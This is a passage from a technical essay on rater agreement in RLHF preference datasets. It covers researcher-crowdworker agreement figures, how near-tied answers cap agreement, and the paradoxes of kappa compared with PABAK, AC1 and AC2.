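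The paper reports two agreement figures of 77%. One is for single raters on summaries from an early model, and the other is for majorities of three raters on part of the training data. Only the first is comparable to the 73% agreement between two researchers, because each researcher also judged alone.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German-language hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed more with the crowd majority (kappa 0.73) than with individual crowd members (average kappa 0.65). Kappa among the crowd members was 0.47. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) found a similar advantage for the majority and attributed it to voting, which smooths out individual differences. Both studies asked people to classify text rather than compare answers,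 but majority voting works the same way in both tasks.

If a dataset contains one label per pair, the relevant figure is how often individual raters agree with the researchers. High agreement between researchers and the majority vote of three raters is weak evidence of the quality of labels that each came from one rater.

### Anthropic's 63%

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, managed their raters very differently. Workers from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and from Upwork chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two answers at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest answer in conversations about everyday tasks, and the more harmful one in conversations where they were trying to provoke bad behavior.

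The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers, who together produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They did not select people for agreement with anyone. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and they hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with tighter checks.

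Bai and colleagues later compared researchers' labels with crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they called "poor" compared with the OpenAI projects. The sample may have been unusually hard, since their preference model (their name for a reward model) was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But the dataset already excluded comparisons on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed many of the closest comparisons.

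The 63% figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, though *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the rate among Anthropic's annotators. Two crowdworkers might have agreed with each other much more often than that if they shared a standard that the researchers didn't, as the summary raters did in 2019.

The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from crowdworkers' choices. A model trained on many people's labels learns what they tend to choose, so it works somewhat like a majority vote and filters out some individual mistakes. The result suggests that the crowd's general tendency was closer to the researchers' judgment than a typical single label was. But the difference was small, and it was measured on the same 320 doubtful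 examples.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a larger difference of this kind. Crowdworkers and several language models coded texts from 14 published papers, 20 texts per paper. Krippendorff's alpha with a reference group of human coders averaged 0.199 for the crowdworkers and 0.329 for the models, and the models were closer to the reference group in 11 of the 14 papers. The task was again classification, but the result shows that low agreement between crowdworkers and a reference group doesn't necessarily mean the task is too subjective for anything to do better.

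Whether 63% is a bad result depends on what Anthropic wanted from its raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgments to new cases, those who supply evidence about facts or a community's views, and those who have some authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgments, the designers' own labels are the right test, and a designer can overrule a rater. If raters speak for the public, testing them against designers defeats the purpose, and even agreement among raters is a poor test because the public is divided.

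Coyne puts all three OpenAI projects, including InstructGPT, in the first group and Anthropic's in the second. On that reading, 63% measures how far crowdworkers and researchers differ, but we can't tell from it which of them made the mistakes. This seems mostly right, but Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor and compared it with OpenAI's, so they evidently still saw some value in raters who judge as researchers do.

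### Whose intent do the researchers' labels represent?

Even when a project wants raters to follow the researchers, the researchers may not agree with each other. Two OpenAI researchers working on the same summaries disagreed on 27% of them, and a rater cannot match both researchers on those items. The 23% of cases in which hired raters disagreed with a researcher therefore should not all be counted as errors. In some of them, the rater may have chosen what most of the team would have chosen. Researcher-rater agreement should be reported with researcher-researcher agreement on the same items, as in the 2019 and 2020 projects. Without that comparison, Anthropic's 63% could reflect disagreement among researchers as much as crowdworkers' failure to follow them.

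When researchers at OpenAI talked to each other first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, warn against taking that number at face value. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people in groups move toward each other's judgments, and the shared judgment is not necessarily better than the ones they started with. Measuring reproducibility also requires people to label independently, which these researchers didn't do, so the 95% can't show that their standard is reproducible.

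Discussion is still a good way to decide what the standard should be. Researchers can then test whether they agree on how to apply it by labeling new items separately. Hagendorff and Fabi propose roughly this order. Researchers or other experts should first agree on criteria and practice applying them until their own agreement passes a set threshold. Only then should anyone use their labels to judge hired raters, starting with a small group. However, a team may reach the threshold by settling on criteria that are easy to apply but leave out much of what makes an answer good.

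Screening raters makes the agreement figures harder to interpret. When Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for InstructGPT, for example, they favored those who agreed with them. They also wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7 on applicants' answers to sensitive prompts, and they made the final choice subjectively. If a team selects raters partly because they agree with it, their later agreement is partly a result of hiring, so it is weaker evidence that the written instructions would lead other people to the same choices.

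Luck also inflates the agreement scores of raters who pass a selection test. Suppose every applicant would agree with the researchers on 73% of comparisons in the long run, and the test has 50 comparisons and a cutoff of 75%. About 38% of applicants would pass, with an average score of 79%. On new comparisons, their agreement would fall back to 73%, the same as that of the applicants who failed. A developer should therefore measure agreement on comparisons that weren't used to select the raters.

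InstructGPT's second group of raters, who took no screening test, preferred the InstructGPT models over GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. So the overall ranking of the models did not depend on hiring people who agreed with the researchers. Agreement on individual answers is harder to establish, because one model can be clearly better on average even when raters disagree about many of its answers.

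Finally, InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, not the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. Neither the raters nor the researchers could see how the customer would use an answer. They could agree that a short product description was best and both be wrong if the customer needed a long one for a catalog. The AttuneBench pilot gives a sense of how hard such guessing is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim that researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences.

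### Checks from 2025 and 2026

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and collect data, describes in detail how OpenAI recruited and screened raters for InstructGPT, but found no such information for GPT-4 and later work. OpenAI may well run such checks privately, but outsiders can't tell whether its current raters agree with its researchers more than those of 2022 did.

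In some recent projects, specialists set the standards. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts write them, and a largely separate group of experienced people, such as tenured scholars and veteran journalists, applies them to model answers. The project measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. A senior expert settles each disputed item, and if people keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites it. The team then uses the finished labels to calibrate AI judges, which are language models that grade answers in place of people.

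This is a sensible way to find vague instructions. But an alpha from the second group measures only how consistently its members apply the standards. If they all misread a standard in the same way, they won't disagree, so no senior expert will see the item. To catch such errors, senior experts would have to label a random sample of items blind, including those everyone else agreed on.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) directly compares researchers with the people they recruited by reanalyzing the human judgments behind MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark from 2023. The benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts had both judged some of the same pairs of responses, with ties allowed. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time. They chose opposite winners on only 8.5% of the items, and on 22% one group chose a tie while the other chose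 a winner.

The creators and the experts seldom chose opposite winners, but they often disagreed on whether a difference was big enough to count. Clearer instructions about ties might remove much of that disagreement. The true disagreement rate is probably higher, because the analysis leaves out every item on which a group was split. Hiring experts does not by itself guarantee the labels the creators would have given. Jha found similar rates in MultiPref, another dataset, where experts and ordinary crowdworkers labeled the same pairs. Their labels differed 23.6% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

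How much the disagreement matters depends on how the labels are used. On each dataset, the two groups' labels rank the same six models identically, because most disagreements cancel out when averaged over many answers. But Jha estimates that with ten models, switching from one MultiPref group to the other would change the ranking 86% of the time. Jha also expects the choice of raters to matter when training a reward model, which learns from individual labels, but did not train one to test this.

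Developers can also check labels against written principles instead of the researchers' own choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles from an earlier project. They then looked at pairs where at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other. The human label went against the principles on 28.9% of such pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

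This method is cheap enough to cover far more than 320 examples, and anyone can inspect the principles, unlike a researcher's private judgment. But the people who labeled the data didn't work from these principles, and Anthropic explicitly let its raters use their own ideas of harm. The result also depends on what raters were asked. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels safety and helpfulness separately, the safety labels went against the principles on 14.0% of pairs and the helpfulness labels on 20.0%. Some labels that look arbitrary are therefore reasonable answers to a different question. GPT-4o can also misapply a principle, so a developer using this check would need people to verify a sample of its decisions.

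## How do nearly equal answers limit agreement?

Two raters with the same training and instructions will still disagree if the answers they are comparing are about equally good. Screening raters and giving them clearer guidance do little to raise agreement on such pairs, so a dataset that contains many of them will have low agreement even if every rater is careful.

### From preferences to agreement

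Take a single pair, and let p be the chance that a rater drawn from the pool prefers the first answer. If two raters choose independently, both pick the first answer with probability p × p and both pick the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Either outcome counts as agreement, so

P(two raters agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Writing p as ½ + d, where d is the distance from an even split, turns this into (½ + d)² + (½ − d)². The terms in d cancel, which leaves ½ + 2d². The expected raw agreement of a whole dataset is the average over its pairs:

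raw agreement = ½ + 2 × the mean of (p − ½)²

With balanced labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so

kappa = 4 × the mean of (p − ½)²

Because the distance from an even split is squared, a mild preference raises agreement only slightly. If 60% of the pool prefers the first answer, two raters agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. Agreement rises to 58% if 70% prefer it and to 82% if 90% do.

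The Bradley-Terry model gives p for any gap between the two answers' reward scores, and p then gives the agreement.

| Score gap | Share of raters who prefer the better answer | Raw agreement | Kappa if every pair had this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.82 |

If every pair had the same gap, the usual range of 60% to 75% agreement would correspond to gaps between about 1 and 1.8. Reaching Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 would require a gap of about 2.9, where 95 out of 100 raters prefer the same answer. Few developers would want a dataset made up only of such pairs, because a reward model also has to learn finer distinctions.

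The value of p depends on the raters as well as the answers. Raters who check facts will notice an error that others miss, which moves p away from one half and raises agreement. Training therefore helps when the answers differ in quality, but it can't help much when they really are equally good, unless the developer adds a rule for breaking ties.

### Different datasets with the same agreement

Raw agreement depends only on an average, so very different datasets can have the same figure. If two raters agree on 72% of pairs, every pair could have p = 0.83, meaning that about one rater in six rejects the more popular answer. The same figure could also arise if everyone chooses alike on 44% of the pairs and the other 56% are coin flips, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72. Every label in the first dataset is informative but fallible, while more than half of the labels in the second are pure noise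 and the rest need no checking.

Adding a third rater doesn't help distinguish the two datasets. If p is the chance that a rater picks the first answer in a pair, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three all agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the two-rater agreement rate determines the three-rater rate. If raw agreement between two raters is 72%, three raters will be unanimous on 58% of pairs in both datasets.

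Counting how often a fourth rater matches the majority vote of the first three does distinguish the two datasets. In the first, the majority picks the favorite about 92% of the time, and the fourth rater matches the majority on about 78% of pairs. In the second, the majority vote on a coin-flip pair is also random, so the overall match rate stays at 72%.

If each rater prefers the first answer in a pair with probability p, replacing one rater with a majority vote of three raises agreement with a further rater by k(1 − k)/4, where k = (2p − 1)². The gain is zero when raters choose at random, because there is no majority preference to find, and when they are unanimous, because there is no disagreement to correct. For a given raw agreement, the average gain is largest when all pairs have the same p. A dataset with 72% raw agreement can therefore reach at most about 78% agreement between the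 vote and a further rater.

In the OpenAI summarization project, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If a researcher behaves like one more rater from the same pool, the largest possible gain was six points, which suggests that the dataset is much closer to the first example than to the second. For example, both figures fit a mixture in which raters choose at random on about a fifth of the pairs and p = 0.87 on the rest.

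Treating the researchers as extra raters is reasonable here, because they agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The votes are less clearly independent, since Stiennon and colleagues let raters discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. The figures also exclude comparisons where the rater was indifferent, so the full data probably contained more near-ties than this estimate suggests.

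The estimate is also imprecise. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for the five-point gain, and their other researcher-rater figures have standard errors of two or three points. The error on the gain may be smaller, because the 72% and the 77% come from the same comparisons. But even a small error matters, because if the true gain were three points instead of five, the same kind of mixture would have coin flips on about 40% of its pairs.

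### Does agreement rise with the gap?

If the formula is right, the same raters should agree more often when the answers are further apart. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Five experts read research reports that six AI systems had written to answer computer science questions. They ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and the researchers split each ranking into three pairs. Two experts judged every pair.

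Experts from the same pool, given the same instructions, agreed on 55.3% of pairs from the two best systems and 73.1% of pairs from the best and the worst. Agreement was 64.1% across three systems of high, middling and low quality, and 57.0% across the top three. The experts could declare ties, so the shortcut for kappa doesn't apply.

The study had 600 pairs of reports and 15 possible combinations of two systems, so each combination had about 40 pairs if the researchers sampled evenly. With samples this small, a difference as large as that between 55.3% and 73.1% would arise by chance about one time in ten.

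A larger study, *ReFigBench* (2026), measured the gap in quality without relying on the raters. An automated judge scored attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, and people chose the better of two attempts. When the judge's scores differed by less than two points, people who expressed a preference agreed with the judge 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. Agreement rose to 58.2% for gaps of two to five points and 87.0% for gaps above ten.

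These figures compare people with a judge, and the judge is probably also less reliable when its scores are close. Still, if 87% of people choose the same answer, two of them will agree about 77% of the time. On the 154 pairs that more than one person labeled, people agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time.

Agreement can be much higher when the differences are obvious. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight raters chose which of two images had the better-matching caption, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average. That would correspond to a p of about 0.97 if all the comparisons were equally difficult. The gap in quality between the two captions was often large, and the raters found the choice easy. Cohen's kappa was 0.85, about twice that for the audio captions described earlier, although the two tasks are similar.

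### Llama 2's reliability figures

In *Llama 2*, which describes a family of language models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared the models with their competitors on about 4,000 prompts that tested helpfulness. Three raters judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which two models they compared, as measured by AC2, one of Gwet's chance-corrected coefficients, which suits ratings on an ordered scale.

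Agreement was lower when the models were closely matched, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT. Llama 2 won 36% of those comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Agreement was higher in one-sided comparisons, such as those in which a mid-sized Llama 2 model beat Falcon 40B more than 75% of the time.

This fits the formula, but evenly matched models don't always give evenly matched answers, since each could win half of the prompts by a wide margin. The many ties here do suggest that a lot of the answers were close. AC2 also tends to be higher when most ratings fall on one side of the scale, so some of the difference between 0.37 and 0.55 may come from the statistic itself.

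Touvron and colleagues also tested how well their reward models predicted raters' choices. Each rater picked the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. The table shows how often a reward model trained mainly on the same kind of labels picked the rater's preferred answer.

| Rater's judgment | Helpfulness labels | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
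| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All labels | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the weakest preferences, the models did only about five points better than chance. This could be because the differences were too subtle for the models, even if people would have agreed about them. Touvron and colleagues write that raters agreed more on clearly different answers, but they give no agreement rates by strength of preference. They also trained the helpfulness model to leave a wider score gap when the rater's preference was strong. With the larger of two settings, this raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the weakest preferences stayed at about 54%.

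The overall accuracy of 63.2% on helpfulness is closer to the accuracy on "slightly better" pairs than to the accuracy on "better" pairs, so weak preferences must have been common. The same model would have scored considerably higher on a test set with more pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

### Can one rater's confidence predict another's choice?

Llama 2's strength ratings came from the same people whose choices the model had to predict. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead asked whether strong preferences from some raters predict what another rater will choose. They used HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA preference dataset in which several people grade how strongly they prefer one answer, from 1 to 3 in either direction.

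For each pair, one rater's label was set aside. If the other raters all favored the same answer, the strength of their preferences was averaged, and the held-out label was checked for agreement with theirs.

| Average strength of the other raters' preferences | Held-out labels | Held-out rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
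| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Strong preferences from the other raters thus added only 3.65 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 4.3). But the effect could hardly have been larger, because raters agreed on almost all of these pairs. The method yields three tests if three raters all agree on a pair and one if they split two to one, with the dissenter held out. The published totals of 7,165 tests on 2,467 pairs fit 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. Two raters therefore agreed on about 97% of these pairs, far above the usual 60% to 75%.

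Selection may explain both the high agreement and the perfect scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA left samples with high disagreement out of the public version of an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2. If it did the same for HelpSteer3, the remaining split pairs would mostly have mild grades on both sides, and agreement in the upper two groups would be close to 100% almost automatically. The audit shows that strength carries some information, but the audit is a poor basis for estimating how much strength would matter in unfiltered data.

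In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, which gives a larger but much less certain difference. The agreement formula also applies to a person who judges the same pair twice, if they have forgotten their first choice. Under that assumption, someone with a strong preference would choose their usual side about 85% of the time, and someone with a slight preference about 71% of the time. These are slight underestimates if any participants switched to "about the same", because the study counted only choices of the same answer as matches.

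Even so, the consistency is lower than one might expect, given that the researchers had tried to avoid near-ties. For each participant, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 whose answers differed most as a result of using the person's memories. The researchers later dropped the "slightly better" choices when they tested their own model, because people repeated them so inconsistently.

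### Why better models can lower agreement

Developers usually collect comparison labels in rounds. They train a model on the first round, then have raters compare new answers from the improved model. As bad answers become rarer, more pairs consist of two good ones. If the typical score gap shrinks from 2 to 1, raw agreement falls from 79% to 61% and kappa from 0.58 to 0.21, even though the raters are as careful as before.

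Agreement falls when the model becomes more consistent, because two of its answers to the same prompt then seldom differ much in quality. If both answers in every pair instead improved by one point, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would agreement.

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over time, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving models, which left raters to choose between two equally good answers. That seems likely, but during the same period Meta also took on more raters, asked them to write harder prompts, and collected longer conversations.

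Developers can partly counteract the trend by changing how they choose answers. Touvron and colleagues drew the two answers from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of word choice. This should widen some gaps between answers, although their share of close pairs still grew.

To tell whether a drop in agreement between batches comes from the raters or the answers, the developer can include some of the same pairs in every batch. If agreement on those pairs holds steady while agreement on new pairs falls, the new answers are the likely cause. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar in most of their batches, using summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. They found that how often raters preferred one source over the other stayed roughly constant.

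### Indifference and division

An even split between raters can arise in two ways. Under indifference, each rater is unsure and might choose differently if asked again. Under division, half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other. Two raters agree half the time in both cases, so their agreement rate can't distinguish indifference from division. Comparing a fourth rater with the majority can't distinguish them either, because that result also depends only on p.

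Asking the same people again does help. Suppose each rater has their own probability of choosing the first answer, and p is the average of these. Then

agreement with oneself = agreement with others + 2 × the variance of the individual probabilities

For an evenly split pair, the two extremes look like this:

| | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 50% | 50% |
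| Division | 50% | 100% |

To use this test, a developer needs several people to judge the same pairs, then judge them again after enough time to forget. The memory study can't provide this comparison because participants judged answers to their own questions that drew on their lives, and nobody else judged those pairs.

Tie buttons and strength ratings are a relatively easy way to check whether raters disagree because the answers are nearly equal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like indifference rather than opposing preferences, though some of it may come from different ideas of how large a difference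 has to be to count. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the 44.0% runs from 30% to 58%.

Zhang and colleagues find far more division in two larger datasets. MultiPref has four raters per pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five, who score each answer separately from 1 to 5, so their preferences have to be inferred from the difference in scores. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

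They then read samples of the diverging pairs and categorized the likely causes of disagreement. The most common was length, which contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors and similar defects contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater mistakes.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. The sample left out pairs with only slight preferences, where indifference should be most common. Most pairs of answers also differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find a reason for a disagreement even when one rater chose almost at random. Sorting the pairs on which raters agreed by the same method would show whether these differences are more common when raters disagree.

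A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that many diverging pairs aren't near-ties. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, with ties allowed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice and 42.6% of pairs that most raters had called a tie. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

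A developer needs to respond differently when raters are indifferent than when they are divided. If raters are indifferent, either answer will do, and more labels on the same pair will mostly confirm that it is a near-tie. If raters are divided, a reward model that scores both answers equally predicts the average vote correctly, but the equal scores don't show that many users would be unhappy whichever answer they got. The developer then needs to know which users prefer which answer, or what the prompt could have specified to settle the question.

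## Why can kappa be low when raters mostly agree?

Near-ties lower raw agreement, and kappa falls with it. But kappa can also be close to zero when two raters match on more than 90% of items, because it depends on how often they use each category as well as on how often they match. In 1990 the medical researchers Feinstein and Cicchetti described two consequences of this dependence that look like mistakes, and statisticians still disagree about whether they are. This matters for preference data because the same comparison labels can give a kappa of 0 or 0.64, depending on how the analyst records them.

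### Two paradoxes

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both paradoxes with tables in which two raters sort 100 items into "yes" and "no". The first two tables differ in how common "yes" is.

| | Balanced | Mostly "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater 1 says yes | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 says yes | 6 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
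| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Raw agreement is the same, but kappa drops by more than half, an effect known as the prevalence paradox. In the right-hand column, rater 1 says yes to 90 items and rater 2 to 85. Two people who said yes at those rates without looking at the items would match on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of them. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 22 percentage points, and the raters exceeded it by only 7. In a more extreme table, two raters each say yes to 95 items and never say no to the same one. They match on 90% of items, but the rate expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

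The bias paradox arises when the two raters have different habits.

| | Similar habits | Opposite habits |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 25 |
| Only rater 1 says yes | 15 | 35 |
| Only rater 2 says yes | 25 | 5 |
| Both say no | 15 | 35 |
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Expected agreement | 54% | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Rater 1 says yes to 60 items in both columns. Rater 2 says yes to 70 items in the left column but only 30 in the right, where kappa is twice as high. The raters' conflicting habits in the right column lower the expected agreement, as they did for the two raters who favored opposite sides of the screen.

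In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two indices that account for both paradoxes. The prevalence index, PI, is the share of items on which both raters say yes minus the share on which both say no. The bias index, BI, is the share on which only rater 1 says yes minus the share on which only rater 2 does. With A for raw agreement, some algebra gives

expected agreement = ½ + (PI² − BI²) / 2

kappa = (2A − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

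Imbalance between the categories therefore lowers kappa, and a difference in how often the raters choose each category raises it. In the "mostly yes" table, PI is 0.75 and BI is 0.05, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.5625 + 0.0025) / (1 − 0.5625 + 0.0025), or 0.32.

### Adjusted kappa, AC1 and AC2

Byrt and colleagues' remedy was to set both indices to zero. The result is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

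PABAK = 2A − 1

This is the shortcut for balanced two-way labels, applied whether or not they are balanced. It depends only on raw agreement, so it removes both paradoxes but adds no information. Byrt and colleagues also advised researchers to publish the two indices whenever they publish kappa.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) instead changes the model of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that raters classify an item correctly when they are sure of it and guess at random between the two categories when they are not. Two raters can then agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and they match on half of those, so chance agreement is half the share of such items.

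Nobody can observe that share directly. Gwet approximates it from the balance of the labels, as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of all labels that say yes. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 as one category takes over. Half of it is the expected agreement, which gives

AC1 = (A − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

In Gwet's example, two raters checked 125 people for a trait. Both found it in 118 people, only rater A found it in five, and only rater B found it in two. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.029. AC1 is 0.94 because 97.2% of the labels are positive, so Gwet's formula gives a chance agreement of only about 5%.

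| Table | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly "yes" | 85% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Similar habits | 60% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Opposite habits | 60% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gwet's 125 people | 94.4% | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

AC2 extends AC1 to graded answers by giving partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of privacy categories for software data, uses quadratic weights. On a scale with K grades, two raters who choose grades k and l get credit of

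w = 1 − ((k − l) / (K − 1))²

On a five-point scale, the weight is 0.94 for grades one step apart, 0.75 for grades two steps apart, and 0 for opposite ends. The average weight replaces raw agreement. Expected agreement becomes T / (K(K − 1)) times the sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ) over all K grades, where qₖ is the share of labels with grade k and T is the sum of the weights over all K² ordered pairs of grades.

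### The dispute over chance agreement

Gwet's main objection to kappa is that it calculates expected agreement from how often raters used each category across all items, as though they had labeled every item at random. If raters were sure of most items, kappa subtracts far too much for chance agreement. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, contrast this with the view of Kraemer and colleagues (2002) that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very similar.

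Gwet's example shows what they mean. Rater A reported that two people lacked the trait and rater B reported that five did, but they never named the same person. Two raters who ticked "present" on nearly every form without examining anyone could have produced the same table. The raters may have been excellent, but we can't tell from a sample in which almost everyone has the trait. Krippendorff defends alpha on similar grounds, arguing that without variation in the data, there is no evidence that raters can tell the categories apart. Artstein and Poesio likewise treat agreement on the rare category as the real test when labels are very unbalanced.

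Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, use this to argue against AC1. With two categories, 2q(1 − q) is the rate at which two independent raters who each say yes at rate q would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. Suppose two raters each say yes to 90% of items, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of items, and their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. If they instead disagree as often as those rates allow, they still agree on 80% of items, and their AC1 is 0.76.

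Vach and Gerke also discount Gwet's demonstration that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias as the distance from a "true" reliability, but defined that reliability using the same model from which AC1 was derived, in which raters are either sure of a rating or choose one at random. This made AC1 likely to come closest to the true value.

AC2 can also be high when raters' choices are unrelated. For example, raters might ignore the answers and choose at random on a five-point preference scale, picking the midpoint 50% of the time, each neighboring grade 20% of the time and each extreme 5% of the time. Weighted kappa would then be 0 on average, but AC2 with quadratic weights would be about 0.73. The AC2 values of 0.37 to 0.55 for Llama 2 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters chose each grade, and Landis and Koch's labels for kappa don't apply to them.

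A better argument for AC1 applies to small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when labels were unbalanced. But this only helps someone who wants to know what AC1 measures. As *Multi-Label Agreement* also points out, nobody observes chance agreement. It has to be calculated from a model of how people would have labeled the items, and choosing a coefficient means choosing that model.

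Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, went further and criticized almost every model. They reviewed 22 coefficients, identified 24 assumptions behind them, and showed that these assumptions lead to 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". They concluded that researchers need a new index and, until one exists, should follow guidelines for using the current ones. Krippendorff replied in 2013 that most of these discoveries were "artifacts of being led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a rejoinder from Zhao's side, argued that Krippendorff's alpha makes more unrealistic assumptions about raters than any other index.

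Much of this dispute is about what "reliability" means. If it means how often raters agree other than by chance, an estimate of chance agreement that treats every label as random is hard to defend. Reliability can also mean that the labels carry information about differences between items, and a sample with few differences can't provide much evidence of that, however often the raters agree. Developers mostly need this second kind of reliability, because a reward model can't learn from labels that are unrelated to the answers. But a low kappa in an unbalanced sample shows only that this evidence is missing, not that the raters were careless.

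Researchers who find a low kappa often turn to Gwet's coefficients and sometimes conclude too much from them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media comments to track harms from AI, had two people check the output of each stage of its system. Kappa was 0.000 on some subsets because one person never used the less common category. The study cites high raw agreement and Gwet's AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. These figures suggest that most of the output was acceptable, but they can't show whether the two people would have spotted the same errors, because one of them gave every item in those subsets the same label.

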